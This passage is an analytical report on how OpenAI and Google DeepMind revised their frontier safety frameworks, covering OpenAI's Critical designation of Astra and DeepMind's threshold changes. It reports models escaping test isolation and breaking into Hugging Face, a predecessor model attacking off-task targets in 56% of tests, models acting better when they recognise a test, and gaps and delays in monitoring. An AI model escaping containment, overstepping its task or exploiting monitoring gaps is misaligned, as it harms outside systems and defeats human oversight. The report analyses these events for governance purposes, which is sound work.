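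An appendix to the framework also counts against OpenAI, because it listed a lack of autonomous ability among the claims the company could use to show that its protection against misalignment was sufficient. Under the framework, OpenAI's argument about GPT-5.3-Codex was therefore a claim to defend in a report on safeguards, not a reason to skip the requirement. If the tests for autonomy were sound, the difference is mostly one of paperwork. The Midas Project's charge has a weakness too. The requirement concerned internal use rather than release, so the charge depends on OpenAI's own staff having used the model on a large scale, which is likely for a programming tool.

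OpenAI conceded that its wording was ambiguous, but the concession was convenient because ambiguity was also its defense against an accusation of breaking the law. It has not published a clearer text since.

### Astra, from warning to release

On the evening of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The table compares OpenAI's actions over the following weeks with the requirements of version 2.

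| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What version 2 demanded |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical; stopped Astra work that fell short of stricter security rules | Additional safeguards during development |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning; kept its largest planned run on hold | The same |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run | The same |
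| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and described its safeguards | A halt until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A review of any safeguard that seemed not to work |
| 28 September | Published guidelines on safety cases for training | Reports on abilities and safeguards, mostly before release |

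OpenAI slowed Astra's development, but some training and testing continued under the stricter rules. The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards, and only to the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the framework required the slowdown, but version 2 of the framework uses the word "halt".

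Whether OpenAI broke that rule depends on when Astra became Critical. Until 1 September, the company said only that Astra might be Critical. In the post designating it Critical, OpenAI also described the safeguards such a model needs and concluded that Astra had them. If that description counts as the missing standard, OpenAI specified it on the day the halt would have begun, so the halt would have ended immediately.

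This may be innocent, since OpenAI needed time to gather evidence and had published its doubts within a day of reaching them. But it also restarted its large run for future versions of Astra four days before the designation. A company that chooses the date of its own designation can always have a standard ready first, so the rule could hardly ever force a halt. Anthropic's 2024 policy avoided this problem by requiring stronger safeguards as soon as the company could no longer rule out the danger.

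The description also has little detail for a standard. OpenAI says the safeguards must "robustly prevent" attackers from using the model in certain ways and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. But OpenAI set no thresholds for meeting these requirements, and it judged Astra ready for release in the same words it uses for High models, that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The developers of the next Critical model would therefore learn little about what they have to show.

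It is hard to say how much of the slowdown the framework caused. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in, though the incident had added urgency. Two weeks later, it wrote that it had paused after the break-in to harden its training infrastructure. The incident would probably have led to some pause even without a Critical level in the framework. OpenAI did not invoke its clause on competitors in any of these announcements, and it accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research although its rivals had made no similar promise.

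OpenAI also deserves credit for how it applied the threshold. Experts had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both from previously unknown flaws. It scored 100% on a public benchmark for exploiting known flaws. When tested on a newer set of 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, it found and used two more unknown ones. The threshold requires "many" hardened systems and flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI read this cautiously, though it could have argued that a browser and an operating system are not many. But its safeguards were ready by then, so the designation delayed the release by only two days.

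### The safeguards OpenAI chose

OpenAI protected Astra against misuse in several layers. It trained the model to refuse forbidden requests more reliably, ran classifiers over conversations, set stricter limits on accounts it considered risky, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to get past its refusals, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, an attacker would still have about even odds of succeeding within eight independent tries, so most of the protection must come from the other layers.

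Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reports that the protections may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, and that OpenAI expects them to hinder some people trying to fix security weaknesses.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would break rules on its own. It gave models the hardest tasks from a hacking evaluation and left tempting targets in the surrounding systems, which a model could attack instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. This is encouraging, but it can't show that Astra's true rate is zero. If OpenAI had run 100 such tests (an invented number) and seen no attempts, the true rate could still be 3%, which is far too high for a model that performs millions of tasks. A model may also behave better because it recognizes a test.

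OpenAI relies on monitors to catch the cases that training misses. They read the model's reasoning and actions and stop anything that looks unauthorized. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own report on the model found a substantial decline in how well its written reasoning can be monitored. The safeguard therefore works less well on the first model to need it under the Critical rules.

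### Rules for release, harm in testing

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework focused mainly on release. It required protection against misuse before external deployment, but required safeguards throughout development only at the Critical level. The harm, however, came during internal evaluations of hacking ability, when models got past the controls meant to isolate them and entered outside systems, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

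OpenAI had not designated any of the models involved in the Hugging Face incident as Critical. Astra was the first model it designated Critical, and Astra had no part in the incident. Following the halt rule perfectly would therefore not have prevented the break-in, because the threshold for requiring protection during development was too high.

The rules on elicitation made testing more dangerous than release in one respect. OpenAI instructed testers to use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because refusals lower the score and hide what the model can do. Fried reports that during the Hugging Face incident, the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products were off as part of the testing procedure. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the incident. Testers had a good reason to remove refusals but less reason to go without monitoring, since a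 monitor that interrupts a model only when it leaves the test environment does not affect a fair measurement.

OpenAI also had to test each model before it knew which protections the model needed, because it used the tests to decide. Until then, it relied on its own forecasts. OpenAI wrote in August that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning, which it "considered the highest-risk workloads", and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools.

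OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the activity it covers, which gives a company a financial reason to monitor only the models it thinks are dangerous. A company that does this will tend to leave out the models whose abilities it has underestimated. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this happened with the model that escaped. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Applying this rule still requires estimating the model's abilities, but the estimate can be much rougher.

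OpenAI's staff had identified the danger and suitable remedies more than a year in advance. In April 2025 OpenAI warned, beside the threshold for High cyber models, that a model able to bypass sandboxing or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. In an appendix, it listed limits on internet access and automated supervision of a model's actions as possible safeguards. Despite this good knowledge, the staff wrote a poor rule that tied the duty to large-scale internal deployment, which leaves out a test that a few researchers run.

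### The September pause and the safety-case guidelines

In August OpenAI described new network controls that should keep a model off the internet even if an attacker, or the model itself, defeated one of them. About a month later, a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI later reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The company had said in August that it had only started to put its new requirements in place, so the lapse doesn't show that the finished controls failed. But OpenAI had considered its protections good enough to restart its largest run more than three weeks earlier.

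The September pause was broader than the one in August because it covered tests as well as training. OpenAI announced it about a week after it began. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the company released its guidelines on safety cases the same day. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable, and is already used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI wrote that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a goal, because each new level of ability brings behavior that is hard to predict.

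*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, gives the most detailed account of the procedure. The documentation must cover how developers train the model to behave well, how they contain it, and how they monitor it. Another member of the team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

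The veto reverses an important choice in version 2, where OpenAI stated that its Safety Advisory Group could not block a decision and that the company's leaders could decide without it. Giving each reviewer a veto helps most if the reviewers judge independently. If three independent reviewers each had a 60% chance of noticing a fatal flaw, at least one would notice it 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). OpenAI's three reviewers work for the same company under the same deadlines, and two of them are responsible for the research that a veto would stop, so the real figure is probably much lower. The dissenting report may do more good than the veto, because someone is assigned to find faults.

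It is less clear who will do the testing that such arguments depend on. The Financial Times reported the end of OpenAI's Preparedness team, but OpenAI disputes the story and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

In November OpenAI described how it now protects models in research, in use by its own staff, and after release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, that jobs stop automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. That order may come long after a problem starts. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, it aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and staff then had another 30 to decide whether it was a false alarm. A model could do a lot of damage in an hour, so the automatic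 stop is a more valuable improvement than the 35-second one, though it applies only when a model reaches the internet.

### What OpenAI has said was wrong

OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the framework by early December 2026, almost four months after it announced the rewrite. Its newer practices are set out in posts and guidelines, which weakens them legally because SB 53 holds a developer to its published framework. Like version 2, the document OpenAI wrote to comply with that law focuses mainly on released models, and it covers internal ones only in some cases.

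OpenAI has said little about faults in the old text. In August it called for a broader approach that would better reflect future models and the environments they operate in. Constantin writes more bluntly that the framework no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building. OpenAI's admissions about its own conduct count for more. It said that it had not monitored all relevant runs and had underestimated a model. It has not said that the Critical rules were badly designed, or explained why a model reached that level before the update, which it had expected to come first.

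Axios reported that most of the framework dates back to 2023. Its age may explain why the thresholds became outdated, but it doesn't excuse the missing standard, because OpenAI knew about that gap when it wrote version 2 in April 2025.

OpenAI's latest proposal has a similar gap. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan that would require all leading developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before their models exceed agreed limits. Like Anthropic, OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind. It wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, which is sensible given the decline it found in Astra. But it has not yet said where the limit should be or what a developer would have to do to pass the check.

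## Google DeepMind's four versions of the Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind was the last of the three companies to publish a scaling policy, and it promised the least. In version 1.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind (2024) called the document exploratory and said it expected it to "evolve substantially". The company has since published three more versions and admitted almost no fault in any of them, so most of the evidence about its misjudgments comes from comparing the versions.

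### What version 1.0 promised

The first version set seven Critical Capability Levels in four areas. The autonomy level described a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. The biology levels covered help with known agents for amateurs and help with new agents for experts. The cybersecurity levels covered automated attacks on poorly defended organizations and severe attacks by amateurs. The AI research levels covered a large acceleration of research and its full automation.

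Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. These "early warning evaluations" would flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round. Anthropic had promised a sixfold margin for the same purpose and later admitted that it couldn't verify that margin. Google DeepMind promised only an "adequate safety buffer", without giving a number that could later prove wrong.

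The company also described five levels of security, from ordinary industry practice to a system in which people generally can't access the weights at all. It described four levels of deployment safeguards, from general filters to reliably preventing access to a capability, which it called an open research problem. It left for future work the question of which safeguards each capability would require. The if-then commitment was therefore fairly specific about what would trigger a response, but the company promised only to write a plan for that response.

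If a model triggered the tests before the safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause deployment or development "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. The second option is reasonable when the first test was crude, but it also means the company never promised to pause if a safeguard was missing.

### Whether the company met its target date

Google DeepMind aimed to implement the framework by early 2025, which it expected to be well before the risks materialized, but it does not seem to have announced that it did so. On 4 February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) published version 2.0, which recommended a security level for each misuse threshold. The new version also replaced the deployment levels with a procedure in which staff write a safety case and a governance body reviews it before general release. These changes filled much of the gap in version 1.0, but the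 company still wrote that it "will define" its early warning evaluations, as it had nine months earlier.

Google DeepMind's conduct is better evidence of whether it met its target date. It published test results for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in April 2025, and in September Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) mentioned "lessons learned from implementing previous versions" in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. This suggests that the testing part of the framework was probably working by about the target date. It is hard to conclude more because the company never listed what full implementation would involve.

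### How the thresholds changed

| | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Critical level | Dropped | – | – |
| Models that undermine human control | Future work | Two critical levels | Two levels, "illustrative only" | One tracked level |
| Harmful manipulation | – | – | Exploratory critical level | Same |
| Faster AI research | Could, for example, triple the pace of algorithmic progress | Has accelerated or could accelerate AI progress, for example to twice 2020–2024 rates | Has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates | Same |
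| Security for weapons and cyber levels | Not assigned | SL2 | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Security for AI research levels | Not assigned | SL3 and SL4 | Same | Same |
| Safeguards not ready | Would pause or add protocols | May pause | No mention of a pause | No mention of a pause |

The body of version 2.0 gives no reason for dropping the autonomy level. The new levels for deceptive models cover only some of the same danger. For example, they don't cover a model that spreads copies of itself on a criminal's orders, because it isn't deceiving the person in charge of it.

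The AI research threshold may hardly have changed between the first two versions, although its factor fell from 3 to 2, because the 3 applied to the pace of algorithmic progress and the 2 to the pace of AI progress overall. In Anthropic's example, algorithmic efficiency and computation each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows 9 times. If algorithms improved three times as fast, they would become 27 times as efficient in a year, and effective compute would grow 3 × 27 = 81 times, as much as in two normal years.

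Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) drops both the number and the baseline years. The company also narrowed the threshold from a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development to one that "has been used" to do so. Read literally, the new wording means a model reaches the level only after it has sped up the research, by which time the safeguards should already be in place. The alert thresholds, which the company sets slightly below each critical level, may give some earlier warning. This definition became less precise, although Flynn and colleagues wrote that the company had "sharpened" its definitions.

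The missing number makes Google DeepMind's claims harder to check. In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the company found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. When Anthropic made a similar claim, METR could compare Anthropic's figures with a factor of 2. An outsider checking Google DeepMind's claim would first have to guess what "substantially" means. However, a vaguer rule avoids the false precision of the dispute over Anthropic's 1.97.

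### Models that undermine human control

Version 2.0 introduced two levels for deceptive alignment, Google DeepMind's term for the risk that AI systems purposefully undermine human control. A model reached the first level when it understood its situation and could evade basic oversight well enough that the company couldn't rule out this danger without further safeguards. The proposed safeguard was an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. A developer could argue either that its model was below the first level or that tests had shown the monitor would catch it undermining control. Once neither argument held, the model had reached the second level, for which Google DeepMind had no safeguard yet.

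In February 2025, the company believed that such monitoring was "an effective mitigation". By September, it called monitoring "one possible mitigation" and described the whole section on misalignment as "illustrative only", with no criteria for deciding whether the risk was acceptable. Yet Flynn and colleagues announced that this version expanded the framework to address misaligned models. This was partly true, because safety cases for the AI research levels would now consider misalignment too. But their announcement did not mention that the dedicated misalignment levels were only illustrative.

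Version 3.0 also added a capability level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. It covers models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind called the level exploratory, so the company was willing to publish a threshold before it knew how to measure the capability well.

### What Tracked Capability Levels imply about the earlier versions

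Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which cover harm that is "significant but not severe". Under version 3.0, a model below every critical level automatically counted as posing an acceptable level of severe risk. The company still applied general safeguards to such models and used alert thresholds to detect when one was approaching a critical level. But nothing in the framework triggered a formal assessment of lesser harms. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a GovAI researcher, welcomes the new tier and recommends that other companies consider something similar.

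The previous revision, version 3.0, had widened this gap by dropping version 2.0's critical level for models that make it drastically cheaper to attack weakly defended organizations. Many such attacks do limited damage individually, so they would be natural candidates for a tracked level, but the company created tracked levels only for weapons and for models that might undermine human control. Rijo (2026) points out in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that the change log mentions several tracked levels for weapons, although the document defines only one.

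The GovAI researcher also complains that the framework doesn't explain how significant harm differs from severe harm. Suppose one model would lead to ten extra attacks that kill 100 people each, and another to a single attack that kills 1,000. The expected deaths are the same, but it isn't clear whether both models add "expected harm at severe scale" or only the second.

The other tracked level, for stealth and situational awareness, has nearly the same definition as the first of the old misalignment levels. The rule is firmer than it was, because Google DeepMind must now assess the risk periodically and add safeguards if it is unacceptable. But the company has put this level in the tier for lesser harm, even though a model reaches it when the company can't rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. The company has also dropped the old second level, for models that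 a monitor can't catch, which is odd in a year when OpenAI reported a substantial decline in how well people can monitor Astra's reasoning.

The new tier is at least in use. The Gemini 4 Argon report separately assesses the model against the critical and tracked levels for both weapons and loss of control.

### The higher security standard

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind recommended level 2 on RAND's security scale (SL2), which is aimed at opportunistic hackers, for the weapons and cyber thresholds. Readers of version 1.0 might have expected a higher level, because the company had compared each of its own security levels above ordinary practice with at least SL3. But it had never assigned those levels to particular thresholds, so the lower recommendation did not break a promise.

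For weapons, Google DeepMind reasoned that the groups most likely to benefit from a model's help have limited resources and so are unlikely to be able to steal the model. But an attacker could use a model that someone else stole, and the company itself noted that a leak could be "highly damaging".

Version 3.1 raised the recommended security level for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation to Security Level 2+. The new standard is SL2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state outsiders. Examples include a dedicated insider risk team, identity checks on staff with sensitive access, exercises that imitate advanced hacking groups, and a 24-hour incident response team. According to the change log, the purpose is "to protect against non-state actors and insider threats". This is the closest Google DeepMind comes to admitting a fault, since it implies that the old recommendation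 did not protect well enough against these threats.

The company raised the standard above SL2 but kept, almost word for word, the argument about poorly resourced attackers that had justified SL2 in September. A reader can't tell why it raised the standard.

Google's actual security may have changed less than the framework's text. Google gives background checks as an example of what Level 2+ adds, but elsewhere in the same document lists them among its existing baseline controls. If it already had most of the other measures too, the earlier versions described its security badly; if not, it had set too low a standard for the fourteen months since version 2.0.

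### Safeguards that depend on other developers

Version 1.0 did not make safeguards depend on what other companies did. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote that its security recommendations would be "of limited social utility" unless the entire frontier AI field applied them. It stressed the same condition when it recommended SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research.

Anthropic made a similar argument a year later, when it withdrew its own promise to reach that level of protection. So at least one frontier developer, Google DeepMind, had seen the problem and written it into its policy by February 2025. This makes it harder to excuse Anthropic's promise as an unavoidable mistake.

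But Google DeepMind's condition also gives it a lot of discretion. Under version 2.0, it could lower a recommended security level if its model was no more capable than widely available models that had not "demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Version 3.0 dropped the condition about severe risks. The other models now only need to have weaker security, because extra protection for one more model would then do little good.

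The company can also judge a model's security adequate if it matches the security of other models with similar capabilities. Suppose three developers with equally capable models start at SL2, SL3 and SL4. If all three had this rule, the two with stronger security could drop to SL2 without breaking it. Google DeepMind has not adopted the conditions in OpenAI's clause on competitors, such as announcing the change.

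Version 3.1 is slightly stricter in one respect. The previous version introduced the conditions for accepting a risk with the words "for example", so meeting them was only one way to justify a release. Google DeepMind removed those words but kept the exceptions within each condition.

### Models used inside the company

Under version 2.0, a safety case needed approval only before a model's general release. Version 3.0 extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that reach an AI research threshold. In version 3.1, the company replaced "large scale" with "high-risk", which it defines as employee use that could enable severe threats, such as building internal security systems or automating AI research. This is a better test because ten people using a model to rebuild the company's security systems could do more damage than thousands using it to summarize documents.

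The rule still leaves much out. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, the company requires deployment safeguards only before external release, and considers its baseline controls enough to prevent misuse by employees. None of the thresholds requires these safeguards during "further development", although the security recommendations apply then. It is unclear whether a hacking test like the one in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face would count as high-risk internal use or as development, so a company could in good faith call it either.

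### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet, but published no safety report with it. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported that this apparently violated the company's pledges. Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on all major new models that advanced the state of the art, and had made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A spokesperson said on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

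About three weeks after the release, Google published a six-page summary that one AI governance expert called "meager", according to *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter*, a digest of Fortune's reporting. On 28 April, over a month after the release, Google added a 17-page document detailing specific tests. TIME reports that the tests showed significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking.

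The dispute returned in August, when 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of violating its commitments. Nolan (2025), *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’ over delayed Gemini 2.5 Pro report*, reports that the activist group PauseAI published the letter. Google called the suggestion that it had reneged on its promises "inaccurate". It also told TIME, after earlier declining to say, that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute and outside experts, including Apollo Research.

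The critics have the better case on publication. The pledges that Nolan and Kahn quote set no deadline, but a promise to report on a new model isn't worth much if the report can arrive a month after the public starts using the model. The case that Google skipped the tests is much weaker. A late report could mean that the tests were unfinished, or that they were finished and nobody had hurried to write them up.

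Google did not violate its own framework by publishing test results late, because version 2.0 did not require it to publish them. In that version, Google said only that it would aim to inform governments if a model reached a critical level and posed a serious unmitigated risk to the public. The episode exposed this omission, and the next two versions did not add a duty to publish either.

The company's practice has improved anyway. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) came out as a separate document that November, and the company's report on Gemini 4 Argon runs to more than 90 pages. The company was also more cautious about releasing Argon. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google at first withheld the model from the public.

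### What the revised text can show

The change log for version 3.1 lists six changes, all of them additions, clarifications or improvements. It omits at least one small loosening. The company previously promised to update the framework at least once a year and now promises only to review it. The log also lists a new description of internal governance, but that section names no councils, whereas version 2.0 named three that might approve response plans. The GovAI researcher finds the new section thin and notes that it doesn't identify who can block a release.

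Comparing the texts can show that a rule changed and often what the old rule lacked, but seldom why the company changed it. The company may have removed the sentence about pausing because it had become less willing to pause, or because its lawyers considered the sentence redundant, since a model still can't go on general release without an approved safety case. The second explanation is weaker for pauses in development, which the old sentence also covered.

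Google DeepMind has said so little about faults in any version that its silence about a particular one is also close to uninformative. In the opening hypothetical example, silence cut the odds that a rule had failed by about half. If a company admits its failures only 5% of the time, instead of half the time, silence cuts those odds by about 3% (0.95 divided by 0.98).

The evidence best supports the criticism that Google DeepMind set its security standard for misuse too low, because its own change log names the attackers that the new standard is meant to address. Adding the tracked levels suggests that the company had overlooked lesser harms, though it could also be ordinary improvement. The changes to the AI research threshold look more like the company dropping a number it didn't want to defend. It may sincerely believe that nobody can measure the pace of research precisely, but it hasn't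 said so.

Google DeepMind had less to retract because its wording was softer. It had aimed to test at certain intervals, recommended security levels instead of promising them, and from the beginning offered an alternative to pausing. When it later dropped the intervals and the sentence about pausing, it wasn't breaking a promise like the one Anthropic had printed in bold. The softer wording partly reflected good judgment, since the company recognized how little anyone knew in 2024 and told its readers so.

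Soft wording also has drawbacks. A company that doesn't commit to a number can't be wrong about it, so its framework provides little evidence that its staff forecast better than Anthropic's. The framework may also accomplish less, because a recommendation that the company can adjust whenever a competitor has weaker security is unlikely to create the pressure that Karnofsky credited for Anthropic's work on jailbreaks.

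## What the revisions have in common and where they differ

The eight cases involve many rules, so for each case the table lists one rule whose fault is fairly easy to establish. The labels for these faults are "unworkable", "vague" and "missed". A rule was unworkable if the company could not have followed it, or if following it would not have achieved its purpose.

| Rule | Fault | Who admitted it | Change | Timing |
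|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: test every three months, with a sixfold safety margin | Interval missed; margin unworkable | The company | Loosened | After a year in force |
| Anthropic: protect model weights from its own employees | Vague; on the strict reading, unworkable in the time available | Karnofsky, not the company | Loosened | Eight days before it applied |
| Anthropic: extra duties once AI can replace an entry-level researcher | Vague, because tests could not settle it | The company | Loosened | Before, as models came close |
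| Anthropic: pause if safeguards are missing | Unworkable for one company alone | The company and Karnofsky | Loosened | Before it applied |
| Anthropic: dated goal for alignment work | Partly missed | The company | Retired | 18 days after the target date |
| OpenAI: rate each model again with its safeguards on | Unworkable | The company | Better test, vaguer pass mark | Before any model needed it |
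| OpenAI: halt at Critical until a safeguards standard exists | Vague, because OpenAI had written no standard | The company admitted lapses in monitoring, not a fault in the rule | Tightened in practice, without a new text | As the first Critical model arrived |
| Google DeepMind: SL2 security against misuse | Too weak | Nobody directly, though the change log implies it | Tightened | Unclear |

Google DeepMind's rule fits none of the three labels, because the company could follow it and it simply asked for too little.

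The table is weighted toward rules whose faults somebody has admitted, so it gives a misleading contrast between Anthropic, which loosened its rules, and Google DeepMind and, in part, OpenAI, which tightened theirs. Google DeepMind also dropped its sentence about pausing and the number in its AI research threshold, without explaining either change.

Companies made half of the changes before the rule in question had forced them to do anything. Because that is both the best time to fix a bad rule and the easiest time to escape a good one, the timing is weak evidence of motive.

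### A count of every change

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) avoids this selection problem by comparing versions promise by promise. For each commitment in an old version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the next one and recorded whether it had become weaker or stronger. Zhu then checked whether the company's own account of the revision disclosed the change and its direction. The table counts promises as weakened if a company removed them or moved them to another document or to non-binding recommendations.

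| Revision | Old promises | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Weakenings clearly announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 73 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 26 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 69 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 13 |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 41 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 11 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 33 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 39 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 0 |

About 83% of the changes to existing promises weakened them. Even if every added promise counts as a strengthening, 156 of the 266 total changes (59%) were weakenings. Google DeepMind's latest revision is the only one of the five with more strengthenings than weakenings.

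These counts give every change the same weight, so losing the promise to pause counts no more than losing the name of a committee. Zhu also used Anthropic's Claude models for much of the coding, and no other person independently checked that coding. When two further Claude models recoded a sample, their codes mostly matched the study's on the direction of each change but matched less closely on how clearly the company had announced it, so the last column is less reliable than the others.

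### The same changes at three companies

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped treating autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind did the same in February 2025, and OpenAI did in April 2025. In the same revisions, each company also made some of its safeguards depend more on what its competitors did.

Only Anthropic explained the change by saying that the ability to replicate was less dangerous than it had assumed. The companies may also have influenced each other. GovAI notes that many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and they could have copied the removal of the replication rule as well. The three changes would be strong evidence against the rule if each company had independently learned that it was wrong, but the record doesn't show that.

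Shared commercial pressure is another possible cause, especially of the clauses on competitors. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, argues that rivals can undercut a company's spending on safety, so voluntary commitments face steady pressure to erode. Companies under that pressure could add clauses on competitors without having learned anything new about their models. The eight cases are therefore not independent, and a pattern across them is weaker evidence than it looks.

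### Which knowledge was missing

Writing a workable rule requires technical knowledge of whether anyone can predict or measure what a model can do, organizational knowledge of whether the staff can carry the rule out, and political knowledge of whether competitors and governments will follow.

Four of the rules in the first table failed mainly for technical reasons. Anthropic could not verify its sixfold margin or tell whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher, OpenAI tested its safeguards badly, and Google DeepMind seems to have misjudged who might steal a model. Developers should be better than outsiders at predicting their own next model, which the margin required. They have less of an advantage in measuring danger, because training a model doesn't teach them how to test whether a novice could make a weapon with it.

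Three more failures were mainly organizational. Anthropic lacked the time to secure its weights against employees and did less alignment work than it had planned, and OpenAI did not write its Critical standard before it needed one. Builders should have their largest advantage over outsiders here, because outsiders can't see how many engineers are free or how long a security project usually takes. So these errors are the hardest to reconcile with the claim that practical experience produces workable rules.

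Only the promise to pause failed mainly for political reasons, and forecasting what governments will do is not something builders are especially good at.

Most of the errors are about models and staff, which developers should know more about than others do. But most of the rules are also about models and staff, so most of the errors would be too, even if developers were very good at judging both. Showing that developers judge no better in their own field than outside it would require knowing how often each kind of rule succeeds. Anthropic met four of its seven closed Roadmap goals, which is a small sample but favors the developers.

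In February 2026, Anthropic reviewed four of its original hopes for its scaling policy. It reported that the policy had made its own staff work harder on safeguards and had encouraged other companies to publish similar policies. It had also hoped that thresholds would create agreement about the risks and that governments would act, but it was disappointed in both. These results suggest that the company understood its staff and was partly right about its competitors. However, publishing a policy requires far less sacrifice from a competitor than pausing would.

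The missing technical knowledge may not have existed anywhere. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted all the best practices found among the twelve.

| Area | Median company | Best practices combined |
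|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as audits and board oversight | 20% | 75% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |

Stelling and colleagues suggest that other industries already have good governance methods, which most AI companies have not adopted, but that good methods for analyzing the risks of frontier AI may not exist yet. If so, organizational faults are harder to excuse than technical ones. But the scores measure what the companies promise in their documents, so they don't show that the best practices work.

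In several cases, such as Anthropic's elicitation and OpenAI's monitoring of tests, the company already had the knowledge it needed. Practical knowledge improves a rule only if the people who write the rule have it and are willing to act on it.

### What a loosened rule can show

A company may loosen a rule because the authors misjudged something or because the rule has become commercially inconvenient. Suppose, for illustration, that the two explanations are equally likely before anyone sees the revision. Suppose also that authors who misjudged something find their rule too strict 70% of the time and loosen it, and find it too lax the other 30% and tighten it, while a company under commercial pressure loosens the rule 90% of the time.

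Learning that the company loosened the rule lowers the probability of misjudgment only from 50% to 44% (0.70 / (0.70 + 0.90)), because a looser rule is likely under both explanations.

Suppose the company also admits that a specific forecast failed, as Anthropic did when it conceded that it could not confidently predict its safety margin. If a company that misjudged something makes such an admission 30% of the time, and a company that is only under pressure does so 5% of the time, the admission multiplies the odds of misjudgment by six. That raises the probability from 44% to 82%.

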